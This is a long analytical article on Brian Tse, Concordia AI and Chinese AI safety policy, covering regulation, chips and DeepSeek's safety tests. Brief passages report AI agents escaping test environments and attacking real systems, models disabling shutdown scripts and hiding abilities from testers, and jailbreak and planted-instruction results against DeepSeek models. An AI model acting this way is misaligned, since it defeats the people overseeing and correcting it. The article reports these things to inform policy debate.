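# Brian Tse's interviews and op-eds on China and AI safety

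## Who Brian Tse is and where he has spoken to Western audiences

Brian Tse is the founder and chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. AI safety is the effort to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by doing things their makers never intended. Since 2019, Tse has explained Chinese thinking on AI safety to English-speaking audiences in talks, podcasts and opinion pieces. In most of them, he responds to the belief, common in American technology and policy circles, that China does not care about AI safety and that it would therefore be too risky for the United States to do so.

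Tse talks mostly about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and frontier risks (the severe harm such models could cause). Examples of these risks include help with making biological weapons, a large cyberattack, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Many people who worry about loss of control have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities.

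### Career

Tse gave the fullest account of his own path in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* (2025), a podcast episode of two hours and 44 minutes. He started in AI about ten years earlier, at Tsinghua University in Beijing and at a start-up working on deep learning hardware. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, appeared during this period, and Tse said the governance questions it raised captivated him more than the program did. He moved to Britain and became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at the University of Oxford. There he studied how the world had governed earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses.

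Tse then became a senior advisor to the Partnership on AI, a consortium where companies and other groups discuss good practice, and around 2019 he consulted for OpenAI on how to release early language models such as GPT-2. He later returned to Beijing and worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on what he called one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution. He founded Concordia at about that time.

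SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025), a contributor's biography from a Singapore conference on AI, mentions that Tse used to be an investment banker at J.P. Morgan. GovAI's *Brian Tse* credits him with the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. The GovAI biography also lists studies at Harvard, Tsinghua and the University of Hong Kong.

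Tse learned much of his vocabulary in the Western AI safety community, which makes him easy for Western listeners to follow. It may also skew his account of Chinese policy, because someone with this background will notice the parts that resemble concerns common in Oxford or San Francisco. Those may not be the parts Chinese officials spend most of their time on.

### Concordia AI

Tse says Concordia works in three areas. In one of them, standards and policy, it takes part in national standard-setting committees and advises government bodies. The two most important Chinese institutions here are TC260, the national standards committee that issues AI safety standards and the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the regulator that approves public AI services. The CAC requires pre-deployment testing, which means a model or service must pass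 safety tests before the public may use it.

Concordia also works directly with AI companies and laboratories, helping them write and implement safety frameworks. The best known of these is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. The Cognitive Revolution's show notes describe it as China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. Concordia's staff contributed to a companion report that evaluated more than 20 models across seven kinds of risk. Many Chinese developers publish open weights, the trained parameters of a model, which makes outside testing easier because anyone can download, run and alter the model.

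The rest of Concordia's work is international dialogue. It holds forums at AI conferences in China and Singapore, and takes part in United Nations meetings and the global AI summits. AIGI's *Kwan Yee Ng*, an Oxford research initiative's page on one of Tse's senior colleagues, also lists Track 2 dialogues. In diplomacy, Track 1 talks are between governments, Track 1.5 talks bring officials and outside experts together, and Track 2 talks involve outside experts only. One subject for such meetings is red lines, which are agreed limits on what AI systems may do or be able to do.

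Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, asked which Western organisation was most similar to Concordia and suggested FAR.AI, a research group that also convenes scientists across borders. Tse saw common ground but said Concordia is also involved in national policy and standard-setting.

Tse therefore takes part in the system he describes. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's flagship AI event, he moderated a roundtable on risk assessment for frontier models, according to Concordia AI. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists him on the steering committee of an international statement on AI safety, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab. He knows the people and the documents first-hand, which few commentators in Washington can claim. But he also has a stake in how the system looks. His own staff co-wrote the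 Shanghai framework with Shanghai AI Lab, and that framework is good evidence that Chinese laboratories work on severe risks. Concordia also advises Chinese government bodies and presumably has reasons not to embarrass them.

But Concordia AI also publishes bad news, which an organisation that only wanted to reassure foreigners would not do. *AI Safety in China*, its English newsletter, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

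It is harder to establish who funds Concordia's work. Tse calls it an "independent social enterprise", Bush China Foundation's *Brian Tse* calls it a start-up, and GovAI's page still lists it as "Concordia Consulting". None of these descriptions identifies a funder, and a social enterprise can be funded by consulting fees, grants or both. Fees from Chinese AI companies would be a reason to discount Tse's praise of them, while grants from Western safety donors would raise doubts about whether he gives frontier risk more prominence than it has in China.

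Most of the factual material in Tse's articles and interviews comes from Concordia's *State of AI Safety in China* reports. Concordia published the first in 2023 and has released a new edition each year since, most recently on 14 July 2026. The first edition covered domestic rules, international governance, technical research, expert opinion, voluntary company practices and public opinion. In the 2025 edition, Concordia counted around 31 Chinese groups that had published at least a few papers on AI safety, concentrated in Beijing, Shanghai, Hangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Much of this material rests on public documents that people who read Chinese can check, but those who don't will often have to rely on Concordia's own work to verify what Tse says.

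### The belief he answers

Tse opened his 2025 op-ed in TIME with the line "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" Concordia AI's *Op-Ed* reprints the line and the paragraphs that follow. He called this logic flawed and said it gave cover to "a reckless race to the bottom". In his account, the argument is that regulation slows American companies down while China, which supposedly does not prioritise safety, will not slow down, so racing ahead, even recklessly, is the safer bet in the long run.

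Shortly before the October 2025 interview, Labenz attended The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. He reported that many of the AI policy conversations he took part in there started from the explicit premise that China would never slow down its AI development, and some from the premise that China does not care about AI safety. Technical staff of frontier AI developers were among the people talking this way. In his view, people use these assumptions to justify aggressive timetables for building larger models, partnerships with the military, and export controls that cut China off from advanced chips. Later in the episode he called the appeal to China a "get out of jail free card".

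Tse's evidence of Chinese regulation and research counts directly against one of his two examples, "China doesn't care", but much less against the other, "China will never slow down". A government can care a great deal about safety and still refuse to slow down. The American conclusion can also be challenged without any facts about China, because a dangerous model endangers its developer's own country first. Tse makes a version of this point when he quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said at Davos in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence if the brakes are not under control.

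It is surprisingly hard to find a named person who holds the belief in the form Tse attacks, so he is often responding to a general attitude rather than to anyone's stated position. The TIME piece opens with a line in quotation marks but doesn't attribute it to anyone, and Labenz did not identify the people in Berkeley. An earlier op-ed by Tse and two colleagues does name people, but the former defense secretary Mark Esper, whom it cites, had spoken of an "existential" race with China, which is a view about rivalry and not about Chinese attitudes to safety. This doesn't show that the belief is imaginary. Labenz has no obvious reason to invent it, and the argument that restraint would only help China is easy to find in American politics.

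### The appearances, from 2019 to 2026

Tse gave the earliest of these talks in 2019 to an audience from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. The organisers introduced him as a policy affiliate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Labenz moderated and asked him questions, six years before the podcast. Relations between Washington and Beijing were souring, and OpenAI had recently held back the full GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Tse complained that people always brought up China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 but paid very little attention to its calls for cooperation on security, ethics and governance. He discussed accidents, misuse and competitive racing as areas where countries might coordinate, and called the talk "forward-looking and aspirational".

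Some of the audience's questions were sceptical. One person asked how anyone could make progress when the Communist Party has the final say over everything, and Tse replied that he could "smell the assumptions" behind such questions. But nobody told him that China was indifferent to safety, and Labenz remarked that the Party had shown awareness of the issues. In 2019 Tse was arguing against a story about rivalry, and the sharper claim that China is indifferent to safety seems to have come later.

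His colleague Kwan Yee Ng dated it to 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, when influential people began to argue that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them. By then Concordia had its first report to use in response. In February 2024 Tse, Ng and Jason Zhou, another Concordia researcher, published the op-ed *To Prevent an AI Apocalypse, the World Needs to Work With China* in The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. They were writing at a hopeful moment. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks at a British summit in November 2023, and later that month Presidents Xi and Biden had agreed to hold government talks on AI, with the first session due in the spring. They argued that China was far more active on safety than many Western commentators supposed, and listed projects for the two sides to take up.

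Tse and Ng appeared on Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* on 9 May 2024, a 59-minute episode of a podcast on AI and equality. Wendell Wallach, a fellow of the Council, a nonprofit focused on ethics in international affairs, hosted the episode. He had known Tse for years from AI ethics meetings. The episode took its title from Concordia's report and was prompted by the momentum from Bletchley and a United Nations General Assembly resolution on AI. Ng, not Tse, made the remark about 2023 when answering the first question, about what would most surprise Western listeners, though it matches what Tse wrote the following year.

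American and Chinese officials did meet that month to discuss AI's risks, but no second round of talks had taken place by 13 August 2025, when Tse called this a missed opportunity in TIME. The World AI Conference had ended about two weeks earlier, and Concordia AI had hosted its own forum there, according to its *Special Edition*. TIME gave Tse his most general audience so far, and he filled the opening with evidence about the Chinese government, including a Politburo study session in April 2025. Experts brief China's top leaders at these sessions, and the published summaries signal priorities to officials.

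Labenz asked Tse how someone in Beijing gets published in TIME. Tse said Concordia had its report, wanted people abroad to know how much was going on in China, and had recommendations to make on AI policy. He wrote the piece and pitched it to an editor at the magazine, which had been interested in AI safety for several years. He described the process as "very straightforward" and the editors as professional and open.

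The Cognitive Revolution published its interview with Tse on 18 October 2025. Its audience follows AI closely, and the interview was long enough for Tse to discuss topics such as testing rules, chips and humanoid robots in more detail than an op-ed allows. Labenz was a friendly interviewer, and his introduction asked listeners to place the burden of proof on anyone who uses claims about China to excuse reckless plans. He said he had never been to China and claimed no expertise in its politics. He asked good questions about how Chinese rules work in practice, but he did not know enough to contradict Tse's answers.

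In 2026 a Chinese outlet presented Tse to foreign readers as an expert. Sixth Tone, a state-owned English-language magazine in Shanghai, quoted him from that July's World AI Conference, the first that Xi Jinping attended, in *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*. Tse said that Chinese concern about cyberattacks and critical infrastructure was growing, and that many experts feared threats were developing faster than society's defences. He also said that China was positioning itself as "an architect of multilateral AI governance".

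The argument he had set out to answer was still circulating that autumn. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that President Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering", although the two governments agreed in the same month to hold talks on AI risks. On 1 December the Bloomberg columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was still writing about "America's favorite 'but-China' argument", and thought that new Chinese safety research undermined it.

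## The claim that China's government takes frontier AI risk seriously

Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, the TIME op-ed of August 2025, argued that Chinese leaders see safety as a precondition for moving fast. He filled out the argument two months later on The Cognitive Revolution. Together, the two versions rest on four premises:

1. China's leaders have named AI safety a national priority.
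2. When the leaders name a priority, officials and companies act on it.
3. China already has binding rules on AI, including tests that companies must pass before release.
4. Chinese standards bodies now write about loss of control and weapons misuse, as well as harmful content.

All four are true to some degree, but mostly of different things. The binding rules mainly cover what chatbots may say, and the documents on frontier risk are not binding.

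### What the leaders have said

Tse starts with the Third Plenum of July 2024, where the Communist Party's leadership set economic and social policy for years ahead and called for an oversight system to keep AI safe. In February 2025 the government added AI to its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Tse told Labenz this suggests that officials don't see AI "simply as a content control issue". Xi Jinping spoke of "unprecedented" risks at a Politburo study session in April 2025. Tse found the published summary of the session much more detailed on safety than earlier high-level statements, because it set out stages of risk management: monitoring the technology, giving early warning and responding to emergencies.

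These statements indicate that at least some of China's top leaders have thought about the problem, but the statements are short. The plenum's call is a single clause in a decision of 60 articles, and most of the April summary was about self-reliance in chips and software and about applying AI. Someone who read these documents without Tse's guidance would probably conclude that China's leaders care a great deal about AI and somewhat about AI safety.

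The op-ed relies heavily on Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's remark about brakes and accelerators, which Tse takes to mean Chinese leaders regard safety as a prerequisite, not a constraint. When Labenz asked the harder question of whether people in China would accept worse performance for the sake of safety, Tse cited Ding's remark again and said Chinese policy documents always treat safety and capability as complementary.

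That isn't really an answer. Everyone favours safety when it involves no trade-off, but Labenz gave an example where it does: a company that filters a chatbot's answers may have to make users wait while the filter runs. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) comes closer to ranking the two goals. It makes innovation and development the "first priority", but also makes preventing risk the starting point and the goal of governance.

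### Whether the statements steer anyone

Labenz also asked why a Politburo study session should mean more than a meeting at the White House, where people say a few things about AI and then move on. Tse replied that local officials study the statements from these sessions, and that investors and private companies watch them closely, so the government can direct large resources toward a goal.

He then said that a direction set by China's central leadership can last for years or decades, while an American executive order may not survive the next president. He also said that the Politburo sets the tone for the whole system, while the White House and Congress may disagree. He added that this kind of mobilisation doesn't guarantee perfect coordination, because people interpret the signals differently.

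Some later developments fit his account. A standard on AI emergency response followed the emergency plan, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* covered both that standard and a new clause on AI in China's revised Cybersecurity Law. TC260 has also published a new edition of its safety framework every September since 2024, and every edition includes loss of control.

But Chinese regulation has been less steady than Tse's contrast implies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four eras. The government regulated very little until early 2020, cracked down on technology companies until late 2022, loosened its restrictions to help the economy until early 2025, and has been at a "crossroads" since. Carnegie attributes these shifts mainly to economic growth and China's confidence in its technology. China kept its ambition to lead in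 AI throughout, but the strictness of its regulation, which is what matters for safety, varied.

Labenz had heard that Chinese mayors and governors win promotion by meeting the central government's targets, and he asked Tse whether any of them were finding new ways to advance AI safety. Tse said local leaders used to chase economic growth until the central government added environmental goals to their assessments, which changed a lot, including Beijing's air. For AI, he mentioned test zones for self-driving cars and, when Labenz asked about safety specifically, a Shanghai consortium on labelling AI-generated content. Neither has much to do with frontier risk. If Tse is right about incentives, local officials will work on frontier safety once it counts towards their promotion, and he gave no sign that it does yet.

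### The binding rules and the 31 risks

Tse's evidence on regulation is stronger. Anyone who offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must first register it with the government. The company tests it for 31 risks listed in a national standard and gives the CAC's local office test accounts so that officials can try the model. Several rounds of feedback and retraining may follow before the CAC approves it. Tse said companies had filed over 500 systems and versions in two years, and he compared the process to a licensing regime. Labenz pointed out that in the United States a company can basically just launch its model. Since September 2025, developers and social media platforms in China have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in hidden metadata.

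The registration rule covers only public services. Tse acknowledged that it doesn't apply to a model that a company uses for internal research or sells only to other businesses. When Labenz asked about approval before training, Tse could cite only recommendations. A Chinese company could therefore train the country's most capable model and use it in-house without registering it. This gap matters little for preventing offensive chatbot answers but a lot for preventing loss of control, because a model can cause harm before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

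The most serious objection to Tse's argument is that these rules are content control presented as safety. TC260's basic security requirements for generative AI services, published in February 2024, list 31 risks in five groups, and the list largely supports this objection.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content against "core socialist values" | 8 | Subversion of state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
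| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breaches of intellectual property, leaks of trade secrets |
| Violations of individual rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
| Unreliability in sensitive uses | 2 | Seriously wrong answers in medicine or critical infrastructure |

None of the 31 is specifically about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack or resists shutdown. A regulator could stretch "terrorism" or "national security" to cover a request for weapons advice, but that would be very different from measuring whether a model has dangerous knowledge. But "censorship" is too narrow a word for the list. Only one group of eight items is mainly political, and Western companies also filter some of that content.

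Tse seems to have misremembered the pass mark. He told Labenz that the authorities must find a model's answers acceptable at least 96% of the time. In the 2024 document, that mark applies to training data, which the company checks by hand using a random sample of at least 4,000 items. For answers, the mark is 90%, on a sample of at least 1,000 test questions. A model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer include some on China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every political question.

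Labenz thought even a 4% failure rate was remarkably high for a government that polices the internet so closely. The actual allowance is 10%, which is more puzzling, but Tse's explanation still applies. The first draft of China's generative AI rules required almost perfectly truthful output. Companies objected during the public comment period that this was technically impossible, and regulators relaxed the requirement.

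Regulators' removal of 3,500 products is weaker evidence than the op-ed suggests. The removals were part of a CAC campaign against AI misuse, whose targets included apps that undress people in photographs, tools that clone faces or voices without consent, and services that had skipped registration. Stopping these is worthwhile but has little to do with frontier risk.

Tse says little about the political side of the rules. When Labenz suggested that the government controls information in several layers, with chatbot output only one of them, Tse briefly agreed and turned to a practical safety rule in Beijing, which bars hospitals from using chatbots to write prescriptions without a human involved. Labenz said he was phrasing the subject sensitively because Tse was in China, and Tse may have been cautious in his answers for the same reason.

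Tse's best reply to the objection is that registration is flexible. Regulators could add tests for weapons and loss of control, and the government has repeatedly said that the system could evolve. This is a fair point, because China already has a regulator with early access to public models and the power to refuse them, and such a regulator would be difficult to build from nothing.

For now, though, the rules may even hold back work on frontier risk. When Labenz asked about DeepSeek's weak safeguards against biological weapons queries, Tse conceded that Chinese companies direct their safety practices mainly at the 31 risks, and that the burden of complying makes them less willing to take additional measures.

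### TC260's frameworks

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework explicitly mentions loss of control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces this to the first edition, from September 2024. The drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The second edition, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

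Tse cited the second edition to Labenz within weeks of its release. He said it covered catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and recommended removing hazardous knowledge from training data. He added that, as far as he knew, this recommendation was not yet part of binding regulation. Labenz was less careful in his introduction, which referred to "national AI safety standards" that address catastrophic risk.

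In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Sheehan and Singer treat the framework's second edition as a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. They also point out that the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content remains, and suggest that the framework could preview technical standards and possibly regulation.

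Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* offers a less hopeful reading. In its account, the CAC did not rush to issue further binding law after its generative AI rules, and has used TC260's annual updates to maintain its influence. If so, the frameworks may be partly a substitute for regulation. The way to tell the two readings apart is to see whether frontier risks move from the framework into the tests that companies must pass.

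### Scholars and commercial capture

Tse also told Labenz that scholars have had almost the highest status in Chinese society for thousands of years, above business people, and that several academics who worry about catastrophic risk have briefed the Politburo leadership directly. He thinks China might therefore be less open than some other countries to capture by commercial interests.

The part about access has support. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), prominent computer scientists and policy advisers began to discuss frontier safety publicly around 2020. One of them, Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI and how to control them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, as a victory for people who had long warned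 about catastrophic risks, but left open how much influence the association would have in China.

The conclusion about capture doesn't follow. According to Geopolitechs, much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policymaking. In Tse's own account of the draft rules, industry objected and soon got much of what it wanted. Advisor Perspectives' *Where the US and China Can Find Common Ground on AI* (2024) praised the regulators for rolling back some of the most daunting requirements. The rollback was probably the right decision, since nobody knows how to make a language model perfectly truthful, but it shows that companies can change the rules.

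Elsewhere in the interview, Tse called the technology and policy worlds in Chinese cities "quite intertwined". Companies also helped write the third edition of TC260's framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The appeal to tradition leaves out the Cultural Revolution, when Mao's followers persecuted intellectuals. If anything keeps Chinese companies in check, it is more likely the Party's power over them, and that power protects against frontier risk only while the Party wants it to.

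### Xi's speech and the warnings of September 2026

Tse's claim about the leadership became easier to defend in 2026. According to The Straits Times, Xi said at the World AI Conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its "intrinsic" and "derivative" risks. It isn't clear what he meant by "derivative" risks. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary in the Party magazine Banyuetan, gave technology ethics, data security and regulation as examples, but TC260 also uses the term for AI that escapes human control.

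The CAC was more specific on 1 September, when Wang Lihong, a deputy director of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five AI risks at a press conference, according to Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). One was "extreme loss of control", and Wang cited recent cases in which AI agents escaped from test environments and attacked real systems. Wang also warned that AI lowers the barriers to entry in biology and genetics, but presented this as a danger to research ethics and did not mention weapons.

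The same list included illegal content and falling demand for traditional labour. A year earlier, Tse had said he was often surprised by how little governments were doing about people's fears for their jobs, so the mention of labour is at least a small change. Wang's final item, "technological hegemony", covered foreign export controls, false test reports that smear other countries' models, and the spread of foreign values through training data. Concordia AI headlined its newsletter of 10 September with the regulator's warnings about loss of control and biology. The regulator did give both warnings, but the headline alone gives a more familiar picture of Chinese concerns than Wang's full list does.

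Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, voiced a similar mix of worries later that month, which combined the continuing concern over content control with other risks. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported that he called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reported that he warned of hostile uses of AI that could harm political, institutional and ideological security and expose weaknesses in critical systems.

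TC260 released the third edition of its framework on 14 September, with much more detail on frontier risk. The preface warns that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves, and that people may fail to foresee or control its speed and direction. The framework describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of isolation to attack outside systems, and it calls for work on shared norms for catastrophic risk. It also lists illegal output and foreign export controls among the safety risks.

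The passages differ in how far they express concern about loss of control in the full sense. According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the CAC's website explained the 2025 principle as a guard against threats to human survival. But in their May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, the CAC and other agencies mentioned "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, which sounds much more like an agent misbehaving during a task. The third framework's principle on loss of control covers both meanings. It singles out agents whose behaviour gets out of control, and it ends with the goal of keeping AI under human control at all times.

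Reporters who covered these warnings mostly thought officials were worried about more immediate dangers. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP story from September 2026, said policymakers had previously concentrated on immediate problems such as deepfakes and child safety, but the hacking ability of the newest models was changing their minds. AFP's description is a little unfair to the people who wrote loss of control into the 2024 framework. But if it is right about policymakers in general, Tse's op-ed described the views of China's expert advisers better than those of the officials they advise.

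Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview carried by Guangming Online's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the newest framework is not mandatory, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The agent guidelines of May 2026 go further and require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

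## The claims that China is not racing to AGI and that its companies work on safety

Tse disputes the idea that China is racing to AGI, which usually underlies the belief that it will never slow down. He told Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese companies and policymakers talk far less than their Western counterparts about when AGI will arrive, and have no clear finish line in mind. In his account, Chinese entrepreneurs mostly want technological self-sufficiency, useful products and profits, and some also hope that free models will help countries with little AI capacity.

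### AGI and the AI Plus plan

Tse concluded that China's "real AI race" is to put AI to use in the economy. His main evidence was "AI Plus", a plan for spreading AI through the whole economy that the central government released in August 2025. He said the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence, and he compared the role it gives AI to that of electricity or the internet. The plan covers scientific research, industry, consumer products, work, government and international cooperation. Its ideas include autonomous factories, farm drones, brain-computer interfaces and the use of AI in philosophy.

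The plan is good evidence of what the government wants from AI in the next few years, but weaker evidence that China has no interest in AGI. A plan for getting factories and hospitals to adopt AI would be unlikely to discuss AGI even if China were interested in it.

Other official documents do use a term that can mean AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to the prevention of risks, and a month later Beijing's city government issued measures to promote the same technology. The term can also mean general-purpose AI of the ChatGPT kind, which was the big news that spring. Tse mentioned the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which works on systems that can plan toward complex goals from very little input. TC260's 2026 framework warns about models that improve themselves, an idea that Western writers usually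 discuss together with AGI.

Chinese experts seem to expect AGI later than many people in San Francisco do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covered a safety report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could lead to loss of control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. This supports Tse's claim that China is not racing to AGI but weakens his case on safety, because people who think AGI is far off have less reason to race towards it or to prepare for losing control of it.

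His claim that China is not racing to AGI fits the government better than the companies. In September 2025, around the time of the interview, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a company conference that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has also described AGI as his company's aim. A company can also build dangerous models quickly without believing in AGI. If Chinese developers try to match every new American model for purely commercial reasons, the effect on safety may be much the same as if they were racing to AGI.

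The best evidence against "China will never slow down" came from Labenz in *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution he recorded after visiting China in July 2026. He learned that in 2023 regulators held up many Chinese chatbot launches for about six months while they worked out standards, which cost the companies revenue and prestige. Labenz acknowledged that the stakes of the AI race were lower then. The regulators also delayed only the launches, and companies kept building larger models in the meantime.

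### The H20 chips

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale there anyway, and then President Trump allowed it in return for a share of the revenue. By the time of the interview, the Chinese government had rejected the chips.

In his introduction, Labenz cited this refusal as a sign of restraint, since a country racing to AGI at any cost would surely buy every chip it could get. But during the interview he found it puzzling, and asked why China, if it was serious about AI, wouldn't import chips while it could and also develop its own.

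Tse said that Chinese regulators worried about back doors in Nvidia's H20 chip that would let someone track the chips or shut them down remotely. Chinese companies weren't buying another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, because they considered it low-quality and somewhat overpriced. He also thought the balance of power had changed since Trump's first term, because the United States now depended on China for critical minerals and because Huawei was making progress. Huawei had just announced a system of more than 8,000 chips and a cluster that would combine more than 500,000.

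Labenz wasn't persuaded. The Western analysts he trusted expected Nvidia and its manufacturing partners to make well over ten times as many chips as Chinese producers over the next five years. If they were right, he would still buy the H20s.

Tse then turned to electricity. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 makes up for its weaker chips by using more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's comparable system. That takes more power, but China has added as much generating capacity in a decade as the entire American grid has. He also pointed to efficient training, saying DeepSeek needed only about 500 Nvidia chips for its reasoning model, R1.

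Neither point really answers Labenz. Cheap electricity makes up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. DeepSeek's efficiency is an odd argument for doing without Nvidia, since DeepSeek used Nvidia's chips. In the transcript, Tse calls them H100s, but DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s, a version made for the Chinese market. That number covers only the training that turned an existing model into R1, and the existing model had cost far more.

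Tse attributed China's refusal of the chips to security, self-reliance and the chance to build up a domestic industry, and never said that China refused them because it wasn't racing. A government preparing for a long contest would care about all three. The refusal is decent evidence against a sprint to AGI in the next two or three years, but little evidence either way about a ten-year race.

### DeepSeek's guardrails

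Labenz's hardest question about Chinese companies was how a model like DeepSeek-R1 could come out of a country that requires so many tests. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in early 2025 that R1 did worse than any other model in his company's tests of whether models give out information about biological weapons, and that nothing blocked such requests. Amodei didn't think the model was dangerous yet, but expected that later ones might be.

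Tse's main explanation was that companies focus on the 31 regulated risks. He said Chinese developers use the same standard methods as Western ones, including filtering training data, training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring for misuse. But he conceded that the vast majority had not published any test results for loss of control or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

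He later added that nobody should judge a country on one narrow measure, because an MIT database lists about 1,000 AI risks. This was his weakest reply, because most of those risks could not kill millions of people, and help with biological weapons is one of the frontier risks that Concordia itself tests for.

He had better evidence in DeepSeek's paper on R1, published in Nature in September 2025. R1 was the first widely used large language model to go through peer review. In the paper, DeepSeek acknowledged that users could remove an open-weight model's protections by training it further, and that reasoning models tend to reveal more risky knowledge. It judged R1 to be about as safe as GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

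Tse also cited Concordia's tests. On SOSBench-Bio, a set of harmful biology prompts, DeepSeek's V3 model refused about 11% of the time and its successor V3.1 about 54%. (The transcript gives the second figure as "554%", an obvious slip.) He said V3.1's rate was around the median of all the models tested.

The median was a low standard. According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia's report for the third quarter of 2025, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the prompts on this benchmark, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. DeepSeek had improved a lot within months, but its model still failed to refuse nearly half the time.

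The US government's evaluation was harsher. On 30 September 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported on several DeepSeek models, including an updated R1. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training, R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1 were also 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. The gap in compliance is too large to blame on politics, though the Commerce Department, which runs the center, had a political interest in the results and promoted them as a warning against relying on foreign AI.

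These results don't contradict Concordia's. A model can learn to turn down a plain request and still give in to a trick.

### Concordia's monitoring of newer models

Concordia's monitoring platform scores each model on capability, meaning how much dangerous work it can do, and on safety, meaning how well it refuses harmful requests or behaves safely. It then tracks a risk index for each type of risk. The 2025 report covered 15 developers and four types of risk. Over the previous year, the highest index had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry.

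Risk trends differed among developers in the same country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk throughout. Risk from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose and then fell in every category except loss of control. Biological risk rose steeply for Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, and loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI.

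Concordia launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026, a few weeks before it reported the severalfold rise in its risk indices. According to Labenz, the new version covered 47 models and added manipulation as a fifth type of risk.

Concordia AI's most detailed 2026 results come from *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which Tse co-wrote. The assessment tested the DeepSeek model through its developer interface, with and without added guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor from April, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

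The model's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help someone find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests. It was substantially safer than its predecessor, and with guardrails on, it did as well as or better than comparable open-weight models.

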